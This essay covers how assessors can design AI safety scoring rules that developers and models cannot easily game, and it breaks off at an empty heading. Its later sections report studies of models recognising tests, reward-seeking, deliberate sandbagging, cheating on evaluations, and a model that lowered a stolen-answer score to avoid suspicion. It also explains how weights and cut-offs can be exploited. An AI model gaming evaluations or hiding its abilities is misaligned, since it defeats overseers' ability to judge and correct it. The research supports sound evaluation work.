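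If the assessor has already measured all three components, it can calculate both combined scores without further measurement and require a pass under both, instead of drawing one at random. Each of the two developers in the example would then have to spend 160 to pass, and neither could pass by luck. Approving a model on a coin toss would be very hard to defend if the model might help someone build a weapon and the assessor already had results that counted against approval.

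An examiner, by contrast, cannot test the whole syllabus. Ederer and colleagues extend their model to jobs with many tasks, where the principal saves money by measuring and rewarding only a random few. They find that rewarding fewer tasks affects effort and risk the same way as making the two rules more unequal. Many AI safety tests are expensive too, particularly those that need experts to spend weeks trying to make a model misbehave.

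Suppose an assessor has 20 areas to cover but can test only five. If it names the five in advance, a developer can neglect the other 15 without risk. If it draws them at random after the developer has submitted the model, a developer that neglects one area has a 25% chance of being caught. To deter a developer that isn't risk-averse, the penalty then has to be more than four times what it saves by neglecting the area. If a developer neglects three areas, the assessor has about a 60% chance of testing at least one of them.

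## The case for changing the formula instead of hiding it

Hiding or randomising a weak formula makes it harder to exploit but doesn't fix it. An assessor can instead change the formula until the easiest way to pass is to fix what is wrong with the model. The assessor can then publish the formula with little risk that developers who study it will game it.

A fragile rule protects the assessor only while it stays secret. Developers can work out the weights from as few as two published results. If they do, they have no reason to announce it, and the verdicts get worse without anyone outside noticing. An assessor can also keep a robust rule secret, but its verdicts don't depend on secrecy.

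Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, report a field experiment in Kenya. A smartphone app recorded how people used their phones and paid them up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they belonged to a certain group, such as high earners. The researchers first paid people to change particular habits, to learn how easily they could fake each one. Text messages were easier to fake than calls. The researchers then trained some rules in the standard way and others to allow for this faking. Telling people how the rules worked reduced performance by 17% on average for the standard rules, but by only 6% for those that allowed for faking.

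The 6% may not carry over to AI models, because an assessor would find it harder to measure what developers can fake, and a launch is worth far more than 1,000 shillings. But the experiment shows that a designer can avoid most of the damage from disclosure without hiding anything.

### Comparing formulas on the same developer

The table shows the easiest way for the developer in the worked example to pass under each of four public rules. The developer's model starts at 60 for refusals, 60 for honesty and 40 for not sabotaging tasks.

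| Rule | Refusals | Honesty | Not sabotaging | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of at least 70 | 88 | 60 | 40 | 28 |
| Weighted geometric mean of at least 70 | 96 | 60 | 40 | 36 |
| Floor of 60 on every component, and a weighted sum of at least 70 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 140 |
| Floor of 70 on every component | 70 | 70 | 70 | 220 |

A geometric mean looks like a natural remedy for lopsided models, because one weak component drags it down more than it drags down a sum. With the same weights as before, the starting score is

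60^0.5 × 60^0.3 × 40^0.2 ≈ 55.3

and raising refusals to about 96 brings it to 70. The developer pays 8 units more than under the weighted sum and still does nothing about sabotage.

Under the geometric mean, the developer still gains most by improving the refusal score. A unit put into the refusal component raises the combined score 15 times as much as a unit put into the sabotage component under the weighted sum, and 10 times as much under the geometric mean at the starting scores. This advantage shrinks as the refusal score rises, but not nearly enough to make the developer switch.

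A geometric mean does prevent extreme neglect. A model with perfect scores on refusals and honesty would pass the weighted sum even if it scored 0 on sabotage, but it would need at least 16.8 on sabotage to pass the geometric mean. The formula therefore sets an implicit minimum, and an assessor who wants a minimum might as well choose the number openly.

Switching to a geometric mean may change few results. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how well prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, tried both kinds of average. France, whose category scores were fairly even, rose two places under the geometric mean, while the top two and bottom two countries kept their places.

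With an explicit floor of 60, the developer must instead use 120 units to raise its sabotage score to the floor. That brings the weighted sum to 60, and raising refusals to 80 adds the other 10 points. This takes fewer units than guaranteeing a pass under the even lottery between two sets of weights, which took 160 and left the sabotage score at 40. A developer who values a pass at only 100 units will no longer try, which is the right outcome if a sabotage score of 40 is unacceptable.

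The best formula also depends on who might cheat. Sometimes a component is an average of several human judges' scores, and a judge may want to help or harm a particular company. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that judges can't gain by misreporting when the rule takes the median, but can when it takes the average. Suppose five judges give 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. If the harshest one switches from 40 to 0, the average drops from 60 to 52, but the median stays at 60.

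But taking the median of the *components* would let a developer neglect some of them. The developer in the example could reach a median of 70 by raising refusals and honesty to 70 for 40 units, even if its sabotage score fell to 0. Because a median ignores extreme values, it can limit a dishonest judge's influence, but it can also hide evidence that a model is dangerous.

### When one bad test decides the verdict

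The main drawback of floors is that a single result can fail a model, even if that result is wrong. Suppose an assessor measures ten components, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 4 points, and sets a floor of 60 for each. A model that truly scores 66 on every component has about a 7% chance of falling below the floor on each one, and so about a 50% chance of failing overall. If the rule required only an average of 60, the errors would mostly cancel and the model would almost never fail. A model needs true scores of about 70 to have a 95% chance of clearing all ten floors.

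Letting such a model retake the tests and keep its best results would also help bad models, just as retries defeat the purpose of randomising the rule. The assessor should therefore average all the attempts.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes that, in safety-critical uses, the lower end of each component's confidence interval must clear the floor. With a standard error of 4 points, the lower end of a 95% interval is about 8 points below the measured score, so a model needs about 68 to clear a floor of 60. This makes wrongful passes rare and gives developers a reason to ask for a longer test, since four times as many questions would cut the 8-point gap to 4. However, many acceptable models will fail until someone pays for those questions. The paper would also let regulators use weighted averages for low-risk administrative systems, where a wrongful pass does less harm.

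A badly designed test is worse than a noisy one. An honesty test might, for example, wrongly fail a model for admitting a mistake. Under a weighted sum, the developer can make up for the low score on other tests, but a floor forces it to train the model to stop admitting mistakes. An assessor should therefore put floors only on tests it has good reason to trust, and let the others count towards the average.

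Strict rules make most sense where one failure cancels out success elsewhere. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI coding agents build video games that match a written design. In 100 games by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the requirements linked to other requirements had a pass rate of 72.4% when the evaluator judged each one separately, and 22.7% when everything a requirement depended on had to pass too. The lower figure is closer to a player's experience, because players can't use a feature if the game breaks before they reach it. But under the stricter rule, if the evaluator wrongly fails one requirement, every requirement that depends on it fails too.

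Floors also don't separate real improvement from drilling, so the 120 units spent on sabotage might only teach the model to recognise sabotage tests. The assessor can fix that only by changing how it scores each component.

### Scoring every version by the worst one

Online platforms face a similar problem under the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, because regulators increasingly treat safety metrics as evidence that a platform complies. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) considers an auditor who uses a detector to score posts from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), then averages the scores of the posts the platform recommends. The platform passes if the average is no higher than a published limit, called the audit budget.

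The same harmful post can exist in several versions, with different wording, captions or thumbnails. If the detector scores one version 0.95 and another 0.15, the platform can replace the first with the second. The platform's average score improves, but users see just as much harmful content as before.

Burnat and Davidson's repair sorts the versions into classes by meaning and gives every version the worst score in its class. Both versions of the post would then count as 0.95, and the platform would gain nothing by swapping them. They prove that this is the mildest repair that treats all versions alike and never lowers the detector's score.

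The repair also puts a limit on harm. Let *H* be the share of recommendations that go to harmful posts, *M* the average repaired score, and α (alpha) the lowest repaired score of any harmful class.

1. Every harmful post has a repaired score of at least α.
2. Harmful posts therefore add at least α × *H* to the average.
3. Harmless posts can't lower the average below that, because no score is negative. So *M* ≥ α × *H*.
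4. Dividing both sides by α gives *H* ≤ *M*/α.

In the main example, α is 0.85. If the audit budget is 0.20, a platform that passes can send at most 0.20/0.85 = 0.235 of its recommendations to harmful posts. Without the repair, the auditor has to use the lowest score of any harmful version, which is 0.10. The limit is then 0.20/0.10 = 2.0, or 200% of all recommendations, which rules nothing out. Giving each version the average score of its class produces a limit of 0.421, which still rules something out but is much weaker than 0.235.

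Burnat and Davidson then worked out what a platform would do if it cared only about engagement and had to stay within the budget. Under the original metric, every recommendation was harmful, because the platform could fill its feed with the version that scored 0.15. Under the repaired metric, the harmful share was 7.4%. The platform mixed a little of the most engaging harmful post, now scored at 0.95, with a harmless one scored at 0.14:

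0.074 × 0.95 + 0.926 × 0.14 ≈ 0.20

Harm stayed well below the 23.5% limit because the harmless posts used up most of the budget. Across 500 randomly generated sets of posts, the harmful share averaged 100% under the original metric and 11.6% under the repaired one. The posts and scores were invented, so the results demonstrate the weakness and the repair but not the size of either effect on a real platform.

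An AI assessor can apply the same idea by writing several versions of each harmful request and scoring the model on its worst result, as the EU dashboard does in its worst-case scoring. If a developer trains the model only on the wording in a public benchmark, the score won't improve until the model also refuses the other versions. Even a developer who knows how the scoring works in advance still has to do most of the work of making the model refuse harmful requests.

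The limit becomes useless if the detector scores every version of one kind of harm below 0.05, because α then falls to 0.05 and the limit rises to 400%. Burnat and Davidson recommend that the auditor remove that kind of harm from the calculation and report it as uncertified. Labelling errors also weaken the limit, because a platform can send all its traffic to the one harmful post that the auditor has labelled harmless. High average agreement between the people who label the posts doesn't prevent this. If the auditor can show that no more than 5% of traffic could go to mislabelled posts, the limit rises from 23.5% to 28.5%.

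Worst-case scoring also shares a weakness with floors, since one false alarm determines the score of a whole class. Its result depends on how many versions of each request the assessor writes. If a model has an independent 95% chance of refusing each version, it refuses all of them 77% of the time when there are five and 36% of the time when there are 20. Two assessors can compare such scores only if they use the same number of versions.

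### Giving easily gamed tests less weight

Some components will remain easy to game whatever the assessor does. The assessor can give them less weight, and economists have shown that the right weight is lower than one estimated from the data alone.

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker who wants to estimate a quality from a measurement that people can inflate. For an AI assessor, the measurement could be a refusal test. Let *b* be the credit the assessor gives for each measured point above average. The more credit a point earns, the more developers inflate their scores, and some are better at it than others:

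measured score = true score + *b* × gaming ability

The assessor's estimate is *b* times the measured score, with everything measured from its average. Its error is therefore

*b*² × gaming ability − (1 − *b*) × true score

If ability and true score are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error is (1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴. Raising *b* towards 1 reduces the error from underweighting real differences between models but increases the error from gaming.

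| Credit per point (b) | Error from ignoring real differences | Error from gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.168 | 0.121 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | 0.102 | 0.214 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An assessor who takes the scores at face value sets the credit at 1 and does no better than one who ignores the test. A more careful assessor collects new data after developers respond, re-estimates the credit, and repeats this until the credit stops changing. It settles at 0.68, where the estimate from the new data matches the credit already in use. But the error is lowest at 0.59. Lowering the credit from 0.68 to 0.59 loses a little real information but removes a larger amount of gaming, so the total error falls by about 9%.

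A credit of 0.59 is hard to maintain because developers then game less, the scores become more reliable, and the latest data justify a credit of 0.74. If the assessor raises the credit in response, developers will game more and the credit will drift back to 0.68. Publishing the rule helps because outsiders can see if the assessor abandons it.

The weight should be lower when the stakes are higher. If a pass becomes twice as valuable to developers, the best credit in this example falls from 0.59 to about 0.42. The argument holds only if developers differ in how well they can game the test. If they all inflate their scores by the same amount, the assessor can subtract it, as with the public cut-off of 80 in the earlier example. Frankel and Kartik also note that the advice can reverse if the decision-maker wants people to put in the effort, as when training for a test makes models safer.

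*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the analysis to a score that combines several measurements. In its model, a developer would distort each component in proportion to the component's weight multiplied by the developer's ability to distort it. The best score gives some components less weight than the data suggest, to discourage distortion, and gives others more, so that the score stays right on average.

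One of Ball's examples has two equally informative components, but people differ twice as much in their ability to distort the second. If decision-makers can see both results, his equations give weights of about 0.34 and 0.28. If they see only a combined score, the best weights are about 0.35 and 0.27. The average squared error falls by only about 0.1%, so the improvement may not always be worth much.

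Ball's score works only if the people who use it can't see the component scores, though the weights can be public. A buyer who saw the component scores would re-weight them according to the latest data, and developers would go back to gaming whatever buyers looked at. But hiding the components stops outsiders from checking a verdict, and the gain in this example is so small that most assessors would probably do better to publish them. Ball also finds that random weights can't beat the best fixed ones in his model, where developers aren't risk-averse.

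Underweighting doesn't replace a floor. Suppose the assessor in the worked example changes the weights to 0.3 for refusals, 0.3 for honesty and 0.4 for sabotage. The developer now needs at least 100 units to pass instead of 28, but can use them to raise refusals to 100 and honesty to 80, leaving the sabotage score at 40.

### Sharp cut-offs

A pass mark makes one particular point extremely valuable. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, calculated the effect for AI agents that compete for a limited number of places. Each agent states how confident it is that its answer is useful, and the system selects the agents with the highest figures. The designers can discourage exaggeration with a scoring rule under which an agent that exaggerates by *d* loses η × *d*² on average, where η (eta) sets how severe the penalty is. An agent just below the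 line gains from exaggerating whenever

benefit of being selected > η × *d*²

An agent gets the whole benefit as soon as it crosses the line, while the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. If selection is worth 0.04 and η is 1, the agent gains from any exaggeration smaller than 0.2 that takes it across the line. Raising η to 16 lowers that limit to 0.05. No penalty, however large, removes the incentive entirely, because some agent may always be close enough to the line to gain by exaggerating.

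Zhou and colleagues also asked language models to report their confidence under different payoffs, with six agents competing for two places. When the payoff depended only on being selected, the models raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on average, and 95.8% of those that had been below the threshold crossed it. Adding the penalty reduced the average rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of those below the threshold still crossed it.

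Their solution takes away exactly what an agent gains by being selected, and they tested two versions. With a tool that calculated the payoffs, only 2.1% of agents crossed the line under one version and 0.8% under the other, compared with 75.3% under the penalty alone. But this requires knowing what selection is worth. In simulations where the estimate was off by 5%, the simpler version selected exactly the right agents in the right order only about 15% of the time, and the other version did so 46.5% of the time. An assessor can't estimate the value of a launch to within 5%, let alone charge the developer that amount.

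An assessor can make the consequences of a score gradual. Suppose that passing is worth 200 to a developer and that raising a score by *d* points through drilling costs 2 × *d*². With a sharp cut-off at 70, developers will drill for up to 10 points to reach it, since 2 × 10² = 200. Now suppose the benefit rises evenly from nothing at 60 to 200 at 80, so that each point is worth 10. A developer in the middle of that range will stop drilling after 2.5 points, when the cost of the next point reaches 10. Developers there with the same costs all add the same 2.5 points, so their models stay in the right order and the assessor can subtract the added points.

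Gradual consequences spread the incentive over more developers, and they don't help if drilling stays easy. In the worked example, raising the combined score by a point through refusals always takes 2 units, so a developer who gains 10 for each point will keep drilling until refusals reach 100. Some decisions are also hard to make gradual. An assessor can limit how many people may use a model, require closer monitoring, or use the "approved with conditions" outcome from *AI Deployment Authorisation*, but it can't partly publish a model's weights. The Federal Reserve's capital requirements are already gradual. Floors make consequences less gradual, since each one adds another sharp cutoff.

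### Checking whether the weights matter

Before deciding whether to hide its weights, an assessor should check whether they affect any verdicts. This is easy for a weighted sum because, whatever the weights, the combined score lies between the model's lowest and highest component scores. The assessor only has to put all the weight on each component in turn. If the verdict is the same every time, no set of weights can change it, so hiding or randomising the weights makes no difference for that model.

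With a cut-off of 70, a model that scores 80 on refusals, 75 on honesty and 72 on sabotage passes under any weights. The developer's original model, which scores 60, 60 and 40, fails under any weights. After drilling, it scores 88, 60 and 40, and whether it passes depends on the weights. It passes if only refusals count and fails if only honesty or only sabotage counts.

The check also works for the EU dashboard's formula, because a geometric mean lies between its parts too. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 60.25 when only safety counts and 64 when only lack of capability counts. If the dashboard had a pass mark of 70, it would fail wherever a visitor set the slider. GPT-5.6 Sol, with scores of 83.7 and 53, could pass or fail depending on the slider.

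An assessor who would never put all the weight on one component can test a narrower range of weights. A weighted sum is linear in its weights, so if two sets of weights give the same verdict, every mixture of them does too. The assessor therefore only has to test the most extreme sets they consider reasonable.

*Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) applies a similar method to the OECD's Better Life Index, which compares living conditions across countries. It searches for the weights that give each country its best possible rank, and some countries do best when only one dimension counts. According to the paper, the method could also find the weights that give a country its worst possible rank. An assessor could use both sets of weights to report the range of ranks a developer's model might get.

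Published indices vary in how much their weights matter. *The Sentience Readiness Index* raised and lowered its two largest weights by 5 percentage points, and at most two countries or regions changed tier. Ten changed tier when two other categories were given 30% each and the rest 10% each. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) found that slightly changing two weights in a ranking of countries' AI development made Canada and South Korea swap places. Weights tend to matter most between places with similar scores, where measurement errors may matter just as much. Repeated scores for the same place in the sentience index typically varied by more than 4 points.

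The component with the largest weight can have little effect on the ranking. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) compares the stated weights of six well-known indices, including the UN's Human Development Index, with each component's actual effect on the results. The two can differ because a component has little effect when everyone scores about the same on it. If all models score between 94 and 98 on refusals, a weight of 0.5 means refusals can move their combined scores apart by at most 2 points. If their sabotage scores range from 20 to 80, a weight of 0.2 means sabotage can move them apart by up to 12. A developer who saw only the weights would concentrate on refusals and might miss that sabotage scores can affect the ranking more.

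The check covers only existing models, but weights also influence what developers do next. The original model fails under any weights, yet a developer who knows the weights can turn it into a passing model for 28 units. The assessor should therefore also check the models that developers could easily produce. If some of those would pass only because of the weights, the assessor can require models to pass under every possible set of weights. This is equivalent to the last rule in the table, a floor of 70 on every component, which has no weights to hide.

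## Do AI systems act on what they know about the scoring?

Hiding weights and cut-offs from a model is useful only if the model would otherwise act on them. To act on them, it has to recognise that it is being tested, have some idea of what the grader rewards, and have information about the weights or cut-offs. There is good evidence that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and that at least some respond to what they believe a grader rewards, but very little evidence on whether models act on weights or cut-offs.

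### Recognising a test

Models now suspect much more often than in 2025 that they are being tested. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a June 2026 overview, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed this suspicion in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much awareness of testing in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

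*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes work by Neo Research, a Singapore company that tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Within a few months, the models' awareness of being tested had risen from near zero to close to that of American models. Neo Research used a set of fictional scenarios, first developed by Anthropic, that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. Because these scenarios are well known, a model might recognise them from its training data and still fail to recognise a new test.

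Even these figures may be too low. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company is therefore making its tests more realistic, but it also relies on evidence that doesn't depend on realism, such as monitoring models after release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that monitoring is getting harder too. Its tests indicate that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

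Awareness alone doesn't show that a score is wrong, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this distinction in a critique of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed. An assessor needs to know whether awareness made the model look safer or more dangerous, and by how much it changed the score.

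### What happens when a model learns that it is in a test

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such a change in Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. The test was a honeypot, meaning a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of its attempts. peralice then added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

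peralice, who writes on the forum LessWrong, did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative. Testing was expensive, so the comparison covers one environment and one change to the prompt, chosen because it had been the most revealing in earlier work. The line is also very obvious and unlike anything a model would normally see. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "very, very paranoid", but peralice changed it after a reader's comment raised doubts.

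The added line revealed that the task was a test, but it also hinted that the test was about behaviour rather than, for instance, programming speed. Fable 5.2 may have responded mainly to the hint. A line describing the task as a benchmark of programming speed would help to separate the two explanations.

Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across peralice's whole benchmark, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. But in some attempts it misreported the numbers in its own code, which made its solutions look legitimate. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grading had exploitable flaws. An assessor who relied on honeypots alone would have overrated its honesty.

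OpenAI and Apollo Research had already found in September 2025 that awareness of being tested can change how models behave. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes how they edited the reasoning that models write before acting. The models took more covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules, when the researchers removed remarks about a possible test, and fewer when they added such remarks. Because the researchers changed the remarks directly, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be.

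In the same study, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to follow written rules against deception. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the training also made the models mention tests more explicitly, so part of the improvement may disappear when they don't suspect a test.

Awareness of being tested makes a model look safer in most of these results, but not all. For *AutoHoney*, researchers at Google DeepMind put honeypots in four real codebases and gave models goals that conflicted with their tasks. Awareness usually discouraged the models from secretly pursuing those goals, but some did so even though they had recognised the test.

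Good results are also weaker evidence of safety when a model may know it is being tested. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

### Guessing what the grader wants

A model that recognises a test can still misjudge what the test measures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that a model's awareness of being tested can make a developer overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. Its example is a study Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures.

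Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work from anonymised logs of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test help explain the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. It succeeded only 22.8% of the time when it guessed instead that it had to resist prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading), probably because ignoring a warning looks like the right answer to that test. The models made these guesses themselves, so cases that prompted wrong guesses may also have been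 harder. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

An assessor who keeps the scoring secret may still not see natural behaviour, because a model that doesn't know what the test measures may guess, and even a wrong guess changes its behaviour. OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight "metagaming", even when the model is wrong about how the grading works. Still, models that did better in the test of warnings also tended to do better in real work, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

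### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied the effect of such beliefs by implanting them. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to see in normal use, because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developer intended behave identically whenever the two agree. The experiment therefore made them disagree:

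1. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents which stated that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. They trained a second copy on matching documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.
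4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise. The larger the gap, the more the model's behaviour depended on its belief about the grader.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model might have disbelieved it or suspected a test. Training on documents reduces both problems.

The researchers used versions of o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. This training was for capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

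| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise nearly as often before seeing any documents, so most of its 78-point gap comes from its belief that the grader rewarded honesty. That belief made it keep the promise even though the documents stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

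The researchers also tested arbitrary style preferences in programming, such as using double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the models followed the grader's preference more as training went on. Their responses changed comparatively little over training when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the models more responsive to graders rather than to any documents they had recently read. Training a model to cheat strengthened the effect. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

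Reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seekers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a small project for a training course, and differences in the models' abilities or in the type and amount of training could explain the result.

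The invented documents are similar to what an assessor puts online when it publishes its rule. If a developer's next model trains on that material, it could form beliefs about the grader in the same way. The effect would probably be weaker, because the researchers trained their models on many documents that repeated one message, while a published method would be a tiny part of a model's training data. But newspapers, forum posts and later papers may repeat the important parts of a well-known rule many times.

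Publishing the rule could also improve a reward-seeker's behaviour. In the experiment, a model that believed its grader wanted honesty broke its promise only 9% of the time. A public rule that gave honesty a high weight might therefore make such a model more honest wherever it expected grading. Its behaviour elsewhere would be uncertain because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, nothing ties a reward-seeker to its developer's intentions when no grader is present.

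Anthropic has seen a model behave much worse when it expected to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model cheated on benchmarks but did no worse than the normal model on other safety tests. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

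Telling Fable 5.2 about a benchmark made it cheat less, while telling Hacker Opus about grading made it more dangerous. The difference could come from what each model had learned about graders. Hacker Opus was trained on tasks that rewarded results however they were obtained, whereas Fable 5.2 may have learned that tests of behaviour penalise cheating. If so, an assessor can't assume that a model will behave better during a test than outside one.

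### Prompted, trained and spontaneous sandbagging

A model may sandbag because someone told it to, because someone trained it to, or on its own. Evidence that a model can sandbag when told to doesn't show that it would do so on its own.

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, credits van der Weij and others with showing in 2024 that leading models can sandbag, or selectively underperform, when told to. Cacioli then gave three small models a similar instruction, to answer as if they were much weaker. Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi 3.5 mini largely ignored it. Llama 3 8B complied, and its accuracy on psychology questions fell from 57.6% to 41.8%, but mostly because it favoured options in the middle of the list, whether or not they were correct.

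The models that ignored the instruction were capable of following it. When Cacioli told them to choose the least likely answer, Qwen's accuracy in economics fell to 2.4%, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing. Qwen could often identify the right answer and avoid it, but it didn't do so when given a general instruction to do badly. Scoring just under a cut-off would take still more control, because the model would have to get a specific number of questions wrong.

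Deliberate training makes models better at sandbagging. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* describes a study in which one team trained gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers when instructed, which it did in up to 90% of cases. A second team then retrained the model with help from weaker models and recovered 88% to 99% of its full performance.

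Assessors still can't reliably tell sandbagging from a real lack of ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which auditors correctly classified only one of five models at first, and two once they could retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an improvement after retraining doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. An assessor can largely avoid the problem by grading the model on its score after retraining, whatever the reason for the improvement.

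Retraining can therefore give an assessor an independent estimate of a model's ability, if the developer allows it. Without such an estimate, a hidden cut-off is of little use. However, Taylor and colleagues caution that performance may be easier to restore in models trained to sandbag than in models that sandbag without being trained to.

There are now reports of such spontaneous cases. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on GPT-6 Astra sandbagging safety research. It also describes a training task on which Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer was wrong but suspected, without having been told, that the answer key would still reward it. The model reasoned that an honest answer would score lower, and sometimes it chose the answer it expected the key to reward.

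Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos that comes closer to aiming at a cut-off. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because it thought a perfect score would look suspicious. It had to guess how high it could score without raising suspicion. Hiding a cut-off may make such guesses less accurate, but it doesn't prevent them.

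According to Kumari, Anthropic accepts in its risk report that a model could underperform on a dangerous-capability test because of how its score will be used. The model might do so to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

Cheating on capability tests usually works against a model that is trying to avoid restrictions. On a cybersecurity test, for example, it can make the model look more capable of cyber-attacks. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that on the cybersecurity tests, the share of attempts in which models cheated ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models had not been told to cheat, and in those attempts they seem to have been trying to complete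 the task rather than to get a favourable verdict.

Cheating to succeed can still make a combined score meaningless. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours if attempts with cheating counted as failures, but over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable. Counting cheating as success rather than failure multiplied the estimate by about 24, far more than most disputed changes to the weights could.

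### Knowing the cut-off

In some of OpenAI and Apollo Research's tests from September 2025, a high score had a stated bad consequence. This gives a model a reason to sandbag and is close to telling it about a cut-off. But the headline rates for o3 combine many different tests and count lying, withholding information and breaking rules as well as sandbagging, so they don't measure how often o3 lowered its score to avoid the consequence.

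Even a clear fall in scores on those tests would not show whether a model avoids high scores in general once it learns that they are unwelcome, or aims just below the stated limit. The difference matters because hiding the limit mainly helps against a model that aims just below it.

None of the experiments described so far tests the effect of changing only a cut-off or only the weights. To test cut-offs, researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by training four copies of a model on documents that differ only in what they say about the consequences of a dangerous-capability score. The table gives invented results for a model capable of scoring 80.

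| What the documents state | Model ignores the rule | Model avoids high scores | Model aims below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores have no consequences | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 50 or more leads to restrictions | 80 | 60 | 49 |
| 70 or more leads to restrictions | 80 | 60 | 69 |
| A high score leads to restrictions, but the limit is secret | 80 | 60 | Depends on its guess |

The comparison between the cut-offs of 50 and 70 matters most. If both copies score 60, the model is responding to the threat of restrictions but not to the specific cut-off, so an assessor gains little by hiding the cut-off. If they score 49 and 69, the model is responding to the cut-off, and the last copy shows what hiding it would achieve.

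### Knowing the weights

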